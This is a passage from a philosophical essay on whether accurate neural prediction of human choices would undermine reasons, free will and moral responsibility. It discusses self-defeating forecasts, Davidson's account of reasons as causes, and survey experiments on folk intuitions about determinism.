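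People can be predictable in one round of a game and unpredictable in the next. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019) reports five experiments with a similar guessing game, in which people relied on their idea of the opponent's strategy after winning and chose more or less at random after losing. EEG activity over the middle of the front of the head predicted the next choice after a win, but almost vanished after a loss.

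None of this shows that the choices are random in principle. Nobody can guess the next digit from a computer's random-number generator by looking at the earlier ones, but anyone who knows the number it started from can calculate them all. A mouse's choices might likewise be calculable from the activity of its neurons. Measuring that activity precisely enough could be very hard if competition also makes errors grow faster. *Mice dynamically adapt to opponents in competitive multi-player games* describes a model of competing mice in which competition made choices more variable and more sensitive to initial conditions.

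### Tomorrow's phone call

Suppose a scanner recorded everything in a man's brain tonight, and suppose his brain were deterministic. Tomorrow morning his sister slips on the ice and phones him, and he drives to the hospital instead of going to work. No one could have predicted this from the scan alone, because they would also have needed to know about his sister, her shoes and the temperature of the pavement.

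The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that a version of this problem holds in principle. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), she argues that even in a deterministic universe, a list of past events, however long, fixes what will happen next only when combined with the fact that the list is complete, because an object missing from it could always exert a force that changes the outcome. Something inside the universe can go on collecting facts forever without learning that it has them all.

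Relativity makes this limit definite. Light travels about 26 billion kilometres in a day, so anything within that distance of a man now could affect him by this time tomorrow, and a forecaster standing next to him can't yet know what is happening at the edge of that region. In practice, events beyond Pluto do not change anyone's plans, so this limit, though absolute, hardly matters for human conduct. The practical limit illustrated by the phone call matters a great deal.

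Folk psychology can't predict the call either, but it predicts how people respond to such surprises quite well. A neighbour who has never thought about the sister can say at once that the man will go to her if she is hurt. To match this, neuroscientists would need a model of how his brain would respond to situations he has not yet faced, which is much more than a record of its present state.

### Telling people what they will do

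Even a forecaster who overcame all of these limits would face another, because telling someone a forecast can invalidate it. In his 1950s essay *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the British brain researcher Donald MacKay considers someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. Suppose a super-observer works out from the person's brain that they will choose porridge, and tells them. Hearing this changes their brain, so the forecast is based on a brain state that no longer exists. If the observer adjusts the forecast to allow for the effect of announcing it, the new announcement has a different effect, which requires another adjustment, and so on without end. This problem doesn't arise when someone is about to sneeze, because hearing the forecast makes no difference. MacKay accepts that if the brain is deterministic, an observer who keeps quiet could be right,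 provided that he also knew about everything outside the brain that might influence the choice.

Fink objects in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that a forecast could take its own effect into account. With two options, such as porridge and prunes, this is easy to check and involves no endless regress. Someone who hears a forecast can eat porridge whatever it says, eat prunes whatever it says, eat what it names, or eat the other food. An observer who knows which of these the person will do can announce a true forecast unless the person will do the opposite of what it says. MacKay would answer that the others could also have contradicted the observer, but that possibility does not make the forecast false. So MacKay's argument shows only that no announced forecast can be right about someone set on defying it, which is less than he claimed.

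The same reasoning applies to elections, where the economist Herbert Simon argued that pollsters can publish accurate forecasts even if the forecasts affect the vote. Suppose a candidate would get 56% if nobody published a poll, and loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%. A published forecast of 55% lowers the candidate's share by one point, to 55%, so the forecast comes true. But Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that this fails if voters react simply to the news that someone is going to win. If a tenth of the electorate deserts this candidate when a poll forecasts a win, the candidate gets 46% after a forecast of a win and 56% after a forecast of a loss, so any published forecast of the winner will be wrong.

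Scriven's main argument is more ambitious because it doesn't depend on anyone announcing a prediction. He imagines a chooser who wants above all to prove a forecaster wrong, has all the forecaster's information, and can work out what it implies. Suppose it implies that the chooser will go left. The chooser works this out and goes right, so the information implied something false. Scriven concludes that the forecaster's information, if accurate, can't imply any prediction at all. The usual reply to MacKay's problem is that the forecaster should keep quiet. Scriven's remark that "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not" is meant to block that reply, since the forecaster would have no prediction to keep secret.

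He allows that the forecaster can succeed with information the chooser doesn't have, and that a chooser with two options can't prove two forecasters wrong if one predicts left and the other predicts right. A chooser who can't work out the forecaster's prediction can still choose at random, and with n options the forecaster will then be right only one time in n.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven assumes both sides have enough time to finish their calculations, which may be impossible. If each has to work out what the other will conclude, neither can finish until the other has.

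Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, avoid this problem by returning to the case of an announced forecast and fixing when the forecaster must make it. Call the options 0 and 1, the forecast P and the action A. A correct forecast requires P = A. If the person always does the opposite of the forecast, then A = 1 − P. A correct forecast would therefore require P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so no amount of knowledge or computing power can make the forecast correct.

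Everything in the situation is still determined, however. Suppose the forecaster prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. The person will then choose 1, and an observer outside the universe could have worked that out. The forecaster could work it out too, but it can't print 1 on the slip that the person will read. It could put a second slip with a 1 on it in a sealed envelope, and that slip would be right. Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven confused what the information implies with what someone in the same world can do with it.

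A device can falsify a prediction about itself without having a mind or free will. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that receives a prediction of which colour it will flash, then flashes the other. Such a box is easy to build and clearly possible in a deterministic world, so she concludes that no predictor inside that world can know everything relevant to the future and also have to reveal its conclusions.

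The paradox therefore rules out a forecaster who is always right even when everyone hears the forecasts. It doesn't rule out hidden forecasts, announced forecasts about people who don't mind being predictable, or forecasts of things that people can't change. It also doesn't rule out a finished neuroscience that predicts every act in secret, provided that noise and outside events don't make this impossible.

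Keeping a forecast secret is hard because acting on it can reveal it. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a man's driving record and refuses to cover him. The man sees that the agent expects him to crash, so he may drive more carefully. A parole board that keeps a prisoner in prison because of a brain scan likewise reveals what it expects of him, and a hospital that phones a patient who seems likely to relapse is trying to prevent the relapse it forecast.

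People who predict each other's actions from beliefs and desires face the same problem. If a neighbour tells a stubborn man that he is sure to take his umbrella, the man may leave it at home. But folk psychology also includes promises, like the one Fodor made to his host in Arizona, which are forecasts that become more reliable when someone hears them.

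## Would accurate prediction do away with reasons?

Suppose engineers overcame these limits and built a device that records a woman's brain and predicts, without error, everything she will do in the next hour. The device also has whatever information it needs about outside events, such as phone calls and icy pavements. The engineers don't tell her the predictions, so she can't defy them. They can still prove later that the device was right by sealing each prediction in an envelope, or by sending it in code and releasing the key afterwards, as *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests.

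At three o'clock the woman, Nora, resigns from a chemical company. She says she did it because her manager had been falsifying safety reports. At four she opens an envelope that the engineers sealed at two, and the slip inside reads "Nora will resign at three."

The safety reports could still be why Nora resigned, even though the device predicted her resignation without mentioning them. An engineer can predict a flood from gauges upstream without mentioning the rain that filled the river, and the rain still caused the flood. We need to separate two things Nora might mean by a reason before we can tell how the device affects her explanation.

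### What moved her and what would justify her

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes a motivating reason, the consideration a person acts on, from a normative or justifying reason, a consideration that actually counts in favour of the act. The two can coincide, as when a government taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. But if ministers bring in the tax because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but not the one they act on. Othello has a motivating reason to kill Desdemona, his belief that she has been unfaithful, but no justifying reason.

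Similarly, the falsified reports might justify Nora's resignation even if she left because the company had passed her over for promotion. The device might help to show which of these motivated her, since that is at least partly a question about her brain. But whether the reports justify resigning depends on how dangerous the plant is and whether she could do more good by staying, which a recording of her brain can't show.

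### Davidson on "because"

In the early 1960s many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. Davidson changed most of their minds with a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and believes that this act is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim. Nora wants no part in endangering people and believes that resigning is a way to avoid taking part.

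Such a pair of belief and desire explains an act only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The two are the same act, but his wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, not why he alerted the prowler.

Davidson then points out that a person can have a reason for an act, and perform the act, without acting for that reason. Nora has two grievances, and either would make resigning look sensible, so making sense of her act isn't enough to show which one she acted on. Davidson concludes that she acted on the one that caused her to resign. He doesn't claim to have ruled out every alternative, but he challenges anyone who rejects this causal account to say what else "because" adds.

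One objection to treating reasons as causes is that causes require laws, and no strict laws link reasons to acts. Davidson's reply, which he later built into anomalous monism, is that the law may describe the same events in other terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law connecting events reported on those pages. So a device could predict Nora's resignation from laws about neurons, and her concern about safety could still be what caused her to resign.

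If Davidson is right, the device might even correct Nora's account of herself. He accepts that people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man might poison Charles believing he did it to spare Charles pain, when he really wanted him out of the way. The engineers might be able to use the device's model to calculate what Nora would have done if she had been promoted. If she would have stayed, her story about the safety reports is at best incomplete. If she would have resigned anyway, her story is more plausible, but the engineers should also calculate what she would have done if the reports had been honest. If she would have resigned then too, either grievance was enough, and the calculations can't show which one moved her.

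Anscombe, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, denies that motives are causes in this way. If a man is planning revenge and you show him that his enemy did him no harm, he has to drop the plan or find another reason. If a noise made him jump and knock over a cup, learning that the noise was harmless doesn't change the fact that it made him jump. The contrast is real, but it doesn't refute Davidson's view that reasons are causes, because something that people can criticise as a reason may also be a cause. The man drops his plan because his belief has changed, as one would expect if the belief was helping to cause it.

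Davidson's causal account does give eliminativists an argument. If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that played even roughly the role of beliefs and desires, then on that account nobody has ever acted for a reason. But however often the forecasts in the sealed envelope come true, they are no evidence that such states are missing. To find that out, the engineers would have to examine how the device works and what it detected in Nora's brain.

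### Why a scan can't say whether she was right

Sellars, whose work led to the idea of folk psychology as a theory, wrote in 1956 that saying someone knows something places their state in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. Other philosophers have since applied the idea to action. Someone who asks whether Nora was right to resign wants an argument, and the device's prediction that she would resign doesn't give a reason for resigning.

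The same gap appears in economics, where some researchers hope that brain data will show which choices are good for people. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses a model in which a smoker has a long-run self and a short-run self, and acts on a mixture of what each wants:

$$U = \lambda u_L + (1-\lambda)u_S$$

Here λ is the weight of the long-run self. Suppose a cigarette is worth −2 to the long-run self and +3 to the other self. With λ at 0.7, the weighted total is −0.5, and the smoker refuses it. If the smell of smoke lowers λ to 0.5, the total rises to +0.5, and the smoker smokes it.

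Brain data might reveal the moments when λ falls, which people remember poorly afterwards, or separate this model from another that fits the same choices. But to call the cigarette a mistake, we have to assume that the long-run self's wishes are the ones that count. Someone who thinks a shorter life with more pleasure is better could accept every measurement and still deny that the cigarette was a mistake. Zhu writes that "no measurement of any kind selects the welfare criterion itself", and notes that the United Kingdom justified its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without any brain data.

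Some philosophers, following Hume, hold that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on what they want. On that view brain data would matter more, because a good enough scan could show what the person wants. But the scan couldn't show that the view is correct, or that the person should act on a desire they would rather not have.

### Announcing a decision and predicting it

So far Nora has learned of the forecast only afterwards. Now suppose the engineers tell her at two that she will resign at three. Suppose also that she isn't the sort of person who would stay just to prove them wrong.

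Someone who says "I'm going to resign" could be making a prediction or expressing an intention. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains the difference with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." If we ask why and the student answers "I've failed every other one in this class", the statement was a prediction, and the answer gives evidence for it. If the student answers "I really want to annoy my parents", the statement expressed an intention, and the answer gives a reason for failing.

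Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates a related difference with a man who takes a shopping list to town while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective's list says "butter", the list is wrong. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in his shopping. The device's forecast is like the detective's list, except that it comes an hour early. Nora's decision is like the shopping list, and seeing the forecast doesn't tell her what to decide.

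Hampshire and Hart (1958) argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* that deciding to do something gives a person a certainty about what they will do that doesn't rest on evidence. Someone who claims to be certain from evidence before deciding has either already made up their mind or doesn't think the matter is up to them. If they are right, Nora can't fully believe the forecast while she is still deciding whether to resign.

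Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi later claimed that a person who is deciding can't give their own choice any probability at all, and Levi defended the claim again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. One argument for it concerns betting. A person who would pay up to $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains is, roughly, 70% confident of rain. Suppose Nora, who doesn't care where she eats lunch, is offered a ticket that pays $10 if she eats at her desk. She should be willing to pay any price below $10 because she can make sure the ticket wins, so the price doesn't measure how likely she was to eat there before the offer.

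In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the claim that people can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. One of his objections is that people usually have better evidence about their choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only onlookers could assign probabilities to them. Another is that the problem would extend to events that depend on those choices. If a man believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes on holiday to Iraq, and he can't assign a probability to going, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

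Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common and harmless. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still working out what it means. Until she finishes, it would be misleading to say she is 75% sure, and there is no other figure to give. They think a person who is deciding is in a similar position, though they admit that much depends on what one calls a probability. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which a person keeps a probability for each option and adjusts it towards whichever currently looks better, until she settles on one or reaches a balance. But the number in that model seems to record how far she has got in deciding, so she couldn't sensibly use it as evidence of what to choose.

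Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position that fits Nora's case best. Following Berislav Marušić, she compares two would-be marathon runners, each with a 30% chance of running. One has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions, and the other needs to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be wrong to treat her 70% chance of giving up like the lottery, because training is up to her. She can still use the figure to plan, just as a smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange support or avoid trying to quit in a stressful month.

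A forecast that is never wrong is harder to handle than a 70% forecast, because it seems to leave Nora nothing to plan for. The idle argument, an ancient puzzle, has the same form. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. Likewise, the device may be right about Nora because she will spend the next hour rereading the safety reports and conclude that she can't stay. If she skipped that thinking because the forecast seemed to make it unnecessary, she would leave out part of what was going to make the forecast true. She may feel sure that she will sign the letter, but she still needs a reason to sign it, and the forecast doesn't give her one.

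### Could people deliberate in a better vocabulary?

An eliminativist can accept nearly all of this but say it concerns only the words people use now. Churchland hopes that people will learn the vocabulary of a finished neuroscience, apply it to themselves, and "displace the use of Folk Psychology altogether, even in the marketplace". They would then deliberate and criticise one another in terms that describe their brains correctly.

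Van der Burg and Eardley object that this depends on two promises Churchland doesn't defend: that some language can carry the extra content of neuroscience, and that ordinary people can use it well enough to get on better with each other than they do now. They quote his estimate that a typical subsystem of the brain has about 100 million neurons. If each has only ten levels of activity, as he assumes for simplicity, describing one state of one subsystem takes about 330 million bits. At the 500 bits a second he allows for speech, saying it would take more than a week.

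People wouldn't need to recite the whole state. They might learn short names for the patterns that matter, as musicians name chords without listing frequencies. But those names would have to be simple enough to use in conversation and still let people predict behaviour better than "angry" and "tempted" do. A better theory doesn't guarantee this, since engineers still use Newton's terms for most purposes although Einstein's theory is more accurate. Van der Burg and Eardley add that if people could use the new language only after some change to their brains, Churchland should list that change as a condition of replacing folk psychology, whereas he presents such changes as an interesting possible consequence.

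This is a strong objection to replacing folk psychology in daily life, but it does little to undermine the claim that beliefs don't exist, because a true theory may be too complicated for everyday use.

A person who deliberates also needs words for more than her internal states. Suppose Nora learns to say that her brain is in state K, which usually leads to resigning. She has predicted her own behaviour, but she still has to ask whether K is a good state to act on. People already use a little neuroscience in this way. Someone who knows they are short of sleep may wait until morning to answer an insulting e-mail, because they don't trust their judgement that it deserves a furious reply. The science helps them decide which of their judgements to trust, but they still have to judge. To replace this practice, Churchland's language would need terms for good and bad grounds as well as for brain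 states. That is possible, but the more those terms functioned like "reason" and "belief", the harder it would be to say that people had given up reasons.

### A device that can't explain its forecasts

The device might also be opaque, like a very large neural network whose forecasts nobody can explain. Nora's colleagues could then predict when she will resign without knowing why.

Her managers would notice the lack first. If they want to keep her, they need to know what would change her mind, and a forecast that she will leave at three doesn't say. Suppose the engineers can also run the device on hypothetical cases, and find that Nora would refuse a pay rise and a promotion but would stay if the company ordered an independent audit of the plant. The managers would then know a good deal about her reason, and could state it in ordinary words, although nobody understood the device. (Xie's experiments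 are a warning that a model can forecast choices well and still get such hypothetical cases wrong.)

Even if we fully understood how the device worked, there would still be something left to explain. In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson imagines that scientists understand the brain so well that they can build a man, Art, from ordinary chemicals and predict all his movements. If Art says "That's a whale", they can trace the sounds to their physical causes. But Davidson concludes that to know what Art means, they would have to interpret him just as they interpret anyone else.

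He also describes a man who goes to the opera to keep a promise. On one occasion the man keeps it, and on another he has the wrong day, though everything inside him may be the same both times. A device that recorded only his brain could predict that he will go to the opera, but not whether he will keep his promise.

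## Would accurate prediction threaten free will and responsibility?

Nora may well have resigned because of the falsified safety reports, even though the engineers had already sealed a slip saying that she would. Many people would still feel that the slip takes something away from her. If the engineers knew at two what she would do at three, perhaps she wasn't free to stay, and perhaps nobody should praise her for leaving. Someone who thinks this may have any of three worries in mind:

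- Determinism: the past and the laws of nature fixed her resignation, so she could not have done otherwise.
- Idle intentions: her brain settled the matter before she consciously decided, and her conscious decision did no work. Philosophers call the general view that conscious states cause nothing epiphenomenalism.
- Bypassing: she would have resigned whatever she believed and wanted, because something produced the act without involving her reasoning.

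Each of these can be true without the others. In a deterministic universe, Nora's thoughts about the reports could be among the causes that fix what she does. In a universe with real chance, a surgeon with an electrode could still bypass her reasoning. And if she weighed the reports unconsciously, her conscious decision might have had no effect, even though her own beliefs and values produced the act.

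### What a correct forecast is evidence for

People make reliable forecasts without assuming determinism. If a friend has always been honest, you can be nearly certain that she will return a wallet she finds, and this doesn't make her seem less free. Physicists can forecast how much of a gram of radium will be left in a century, although on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics nothing fixes when any particular atom will decay. Even in a deterministic world, forecasts can fail because of chaos, outside events or people deliberately defying them.

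A long perfect record would still be some evidence. If each of Nora's acts had an independent 1% chance of departing from the forecast, the device would get 1,000 in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000). If the chance were one in 10,000, it would do so about 90% of the time. But even a flawless record would show only that Nora's brain and surroundings at two o'clock settled what she did at three, not that the state of the world before her birth had settled it.

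The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2006 that neuroscience is poorly suited to establishing determinism. A neuron that seems to fire at random may be responding to unmeasured causes, and one that fires regularly may depend on chance events among its molecules.

The record alone is even weaker evidence for the other two worries, because the device may be right only because it tracks Nora's reasoning about the reports. To show that something bypassed that reasoning, the engineers would have to find that she would have resigned even without a complaint against the company.

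### Do conscious intentions do anything?

The experiments that began with Libet bear mainly on the worry that intentions are idle. Fischborn describes how scientists use them to argue against free will. They first attribute to common sense the view that free decisions have no determining causes in earlier brain activity, then say that the experiments have found such causes. Both steps are open to dispute. Big Questions Online accepts that if early brain activity always completely settled what people do before they thought about it, they would be more like an audience than an author, but adds that the experiments don't show this.

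In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested the feeling of intending an action. A volunteer moved a computer cursor over pictures of objects together with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. When the partner forced the cursor to stop on an object just after the volunteer had heard its name through headphones, the volunteer tended to feel that they had meant to stop there. So people can feel that they intended something they didn't do. This shows that the feeling is fallible, as eyesight is, but it doesn't show that intentions never cause actions.

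The philosopher Alfred Mele points to evidence that conscious intentions affect what people do. In one experiment, researchers asked some women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps in the coming month to write down when and where they would do it. All of them did the examination, compared with 53% of a similar group who had made no such plan. The experiments that Webb and Sheeran combined also support his view, because strengthening people's intentions changed their behaviour. An epiphenomenalist can answer that the brain activity underlying the conscious plan caused the behaviour. Mele can accept that, because on his view an intention that has a physical basis in the brain can still be the person's own.

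### Sceptics about free will

Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist at Stanford, denies free will on grounds that hardly depend on prediction. In *Determined* (2023) he asks why a man pulled a trigger. Neurons made his finger move, and what he had just seen and heard affected those neurons. His hormones that morning, his adolescence, his mother's stress during pregnancy, his genes and the culture of his ancestors all shaped how he reacted. Sapolsky finds no point in this history at which the man acts independently of it. He thinks that if a graduate and the worker collecting rubbish at the graduation ceremony had swapped genes and childhoods, they would also have swapped places. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise, although society may restrain a dangerous person, much as it keeps a car with faulty brakes off the road.

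Schurger, Roskies and Maoz reply in *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* (Scientific American, 2025) that the statistics Sapolsky relies on, such as those linking childhood adversity to later conduct, predict individuals too poorly to rule out free choice. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the statistics as proof, but Sapolsky can say that the unexplained part of people's behaviour also has causes, which nobody has measured. The underlying disagreement is about whether people must have made their own characters to deserve anything for what they do. Sapolsky thinks they must, and better brain scanners could not show whether he is right.

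Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2004 that neuroscience would change the law by changing what the public thinks. They accept that the law's official rules require only that defendants be rational. But they think support for punishing people because they deserve it comes from a sense that the mind is separate from the brain and could have overruled it. They expect this sense to fade as neuroscientists show in detail how brains produce crimes, and they welcome a shift to punishment that aims only to prevent harm.

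Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr Puppet, a murderer whose genes and upbringing a team of scientists chose in order to make him a criminal. Many people feel that he isn't fully to blame. Greene and Cohen ask how he differs from other murderers, whose genes and upbringing were also outside their control. People may be reacting to the scientists' use of him rather than to the fact that his conduct has causes.

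### Compatibilists

The main argument against compatibilism, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls the Consequence Argument, can be put in three steps:

1. Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws of nature.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything that people do.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do.

Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer's *Do People Understand Determinism?* summarises David Lewis's reply, which depends on what "having a choice" about the laws means. Suppose a man in a deterministic world keeps his hand down. Lewis says that he could have raised it, and that if he had, the laws would have been slightly different. That doesn't mean he could have broken a law. Lewis thinks the argument fails if "having a choice" about the laws only means being able to do something that would have required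 different laws. If it means being able to break a law, he thinks the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Van Inwagen defends this stronger sense.

Dennett questions whether the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances matters. His example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said when he refused to recant, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Anyone who knew Luther well could have predicted his refusal, yet he was taking responsibility for it. For Dennett, free will is a set of abilities that people have to different degrees, such as noticing reasons, foreseeing consequences and resisting impulses. A device that predicted Luther's refusal from his convictions would not have shown that he lacked these abilities.

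Dennett also warned that telling people they have no free will might make them behave worse. He imagines a neurosurgeon who implants a device that treats a patient's compulsions, then tells him as a joke that her team now controls everything he does. The patient believes her, stops trying to control himself and ends up in court.

Some experiments seemed to support this fear. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) cite results in which people cheated more, and judged wrongdoing more leniently, after reading that free will is an illusion. But in their own experiments, weakening people's belief in free will in several ways did not change how much they blamed others. Blame did change when the researchers altered how much choice a particular wrongdoer seemed to have. This counts against Greene and Cohen's expectation that a general change of view about free will would weaken the wish to punish.

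### Freedom at the level of the person

Others think people have real alternatives, and look for them at the level of psychology or biology. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) that free will requires forming intentions, having more than one possible course of action, and controlling one's actions through those intentions. List thinks that people who take determinism to rule out alternatives confuse two levels of description.

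Suppose a woman's brain could be in any of four detailed states. By the laws of physics, states 1 and 2 lead her to drink tea, and states 3 and 4 lead her to drink coffee. A psychologist might describe all four as "thirsty and undecided". Given only that description, both drinks are possible, although each detailed state has exactly one future. List holds that choices belong to the psychological level and that the alternatives at that level are as real as anything else psychology describes.

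On this view, a device that read the detailed state could always predict which drink the woman would choose without removing her freedom. List's view would be harder to defend if someone could predict every choice without error from the person's beliefs and desires alone, because no alternatives would be open at the level where he locates freedom.

Critics reply that the woman is in one exact state, so her alternatives may only reflect the psychologist's rough description of her. A tossed coin has two possible futures in the same sense. List would point out that a coin has no intentions, but this doesn't explain why the openness matters. *No Easy Compatibilism* puts his view among recent attempts to avoid the Consequence Argument without denying that the past and the laws are fixed, and argues that these attempts fail.

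In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell argues that there is real chance in physics, so the detailed state of a brain does not fix what happens next, and that evolution has given animals ways of using this indeterminacy. On his account, random activity in the brain can produce different options, and the animal as a whole selects among them according to its goals and what it has learned. Unlike List and Dennett, Mitchell would have to worry about a device that predicted people's choices from their brains without error, especially far in advance.

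Two proposals from 2026 try to make free will something scientists can study. In *Brain Flows*, the neuroscientist Michael Cole (2026) describes the mind as the product of activity flowing through brain networks. He says he used to believe, as he thinks most neuroscientists do, that free will doesn't exist. He now thinks we should ask whether you would have decided otherwise if your values had been different, instead of the usual question of whether you could have decided otherwise if everything had been the same. By this test, Nora had a say in resigning if she would have stayed had she cared less about safety. This is a good test for bypassing, and researchers could apply it with a model of her brain. It won't satisfy Sapolsky, who wants to know where her values came from.

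Paul Verschure, who helped build the wall-following robot that James uses as his model, wants to measure free will. According to RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he thinks free will evolved and identifies it with "responsible autonomy", a set of six control capacities that let an agent, human or not, govern its own behaviour. His proposed assessment, ESRA, tests whether a machine has the mechanisms it needs to act autonomously, whereas the Turing test checks whether it can pass for human. A measure like this treats freedom as a matter of degree, as Dennett does. Predictable people need not score lower, since good self-control often makes people more predictable.

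### What people say about perfect prediction

Greene and Cohen's forecast depends on what ordinary people would think if neuroscientists could predict everything. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, presented volunteers with such cases. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, describe one in which a woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, including how she will vote. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

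Of the 122 students in the analysis, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would not have free will if the technology existed, even though 80% thought it could exist one day.

In another version, read by 166 people, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's brain activity without her knowledge. When they used this power to alter her vote, 80% said that she lacked free will. When they left her vote alone, 74% said that she acted freely, compared with 91% when they lacked this power. Nahmias and colleagues found similar patterns when they emphasised that the mind is physical, and when mind-readers made the predictions instead of scanners.

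Nahmias and Thompson think most people deny freedom only when they believe that something has bypassed the person's reasons. About a fifth of the students thought that Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did, and these students tended to deny that she was free. This explanation fits an earlier experiment by Nahmias and others, in which people were more willing to call an act free when its causes were described as thoughts and desires than as chemical reactions and neural processes, although both descriptions were deterministic. The explanation also suggests an answer to Greene and Cohen, because others manipulate Mr Puppet but only observe Jill.

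### Did they accept that Jill was predictable?

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people had called Jill free because they had not really accepted the prediction. They gave the same stories to American adults online and analyzed 102 people's answers. The basic result was the same, with 94% of those who read about prediction alone saying that she chose freely. But of the people who called her free, 69% said that she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84% said that she could still have switched even once she knew how she was about to vote. Rose and colleagues conclude that people read their ordinary belief in undetermined choice into a story that excludes it.

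One objection is that the story says Jill sometimes changes her mind and the scientists foresee it, so participants may have meant only that she could have changed her mind and the scientists would then have predicted something else. Rose and colleagues therefore gave 68 people a simpler story, in which Jill presses a button with her left hand, and asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could have decided to use the right. Agreement averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.1 when the scientists had manipulated Jill, which answers most of the objection.

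In their last experiment, 105 people imagined the universe starting again from just before Jill's choice, with everything the same. When asked how likely she was to press with the other hand this time, 69% gave a probability other than 0% or 100%. But so did 48% of those who read that scientists had controlled her choice, so some of these answers probably reflect uncertainty about a strange question.

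People answer very differently when a story spells out determinism. In *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves told people that the past and the laws of nature leave only one choice open to Jim, like a train moving down the tracks, and that his choices are "completely reducible to mechanistic neural events". Jim then takes his dog for a walk. Among people who read this story, or a version with themselves in Jim's place, 66% denied that the person in the story had free will and 25% said the person did. When Jim murdered a stranger instead, 65% still denied that he had free will, but more people held him responsible (46%) than did not (39%).

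The wording may have caused much of this. A train can't leave its track whatever its driver wants, so the comparison encourages readers to think that Jim's wishes make no difference. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that people may instead decide first that Jim isn't free and then conclude that his choices make no difference. Their data fit either order. The same caution applies to the statistical analysis that Rose and colleagues use to argue that judging Jill free led people to misread her story.

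Few people may understand determinism well enough for either side to rely on their answers. Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis found in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* that 81% of 585 people made at least one basic mistake about it. Some thought it meant that beliefs and desires have no effect, some thought it meant that things would turn out the same even if the past had been different, and some thought it allowed a person to have chosen otherwise even if everything before the choice had been the same. When Murray and colleagues tested 556 people on three such inferences, only 16 got all three right.

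The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Knobe thinks these answers show what people really believe. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), he reports that people think a computer's output would still depend on its data and code in a deterministic universe, but that a person's actions would not depend on her beliefs and values. They also think that someone in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe concludes that many people hold the extreme view that determinism would destroy human agency. Samuel Murray replies in the same discussion that some people agree both that a man will do something no matter what and that there was a chance he wouldn't. Murray takes this as evidence that people who haven't studied philosophy have no concept of determinism. Knobe suspects that they have conflicting intuitions, as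 philosophers do.

Neither reading suggests that neuroscience will soon change people's minds about punishment. If Nahmias is right, perfect prediction doesn't bother people as long as nobody interferes with the choices being predicted. If Rose and colleagues are right, it should bother people, but they go on believing in undetermined choice. Rose and colleagues expect that belief to survive even if people accept perfect prediction on reflection, much as many people who accept evolution still tend to see purposes in nature.

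### What the law asks

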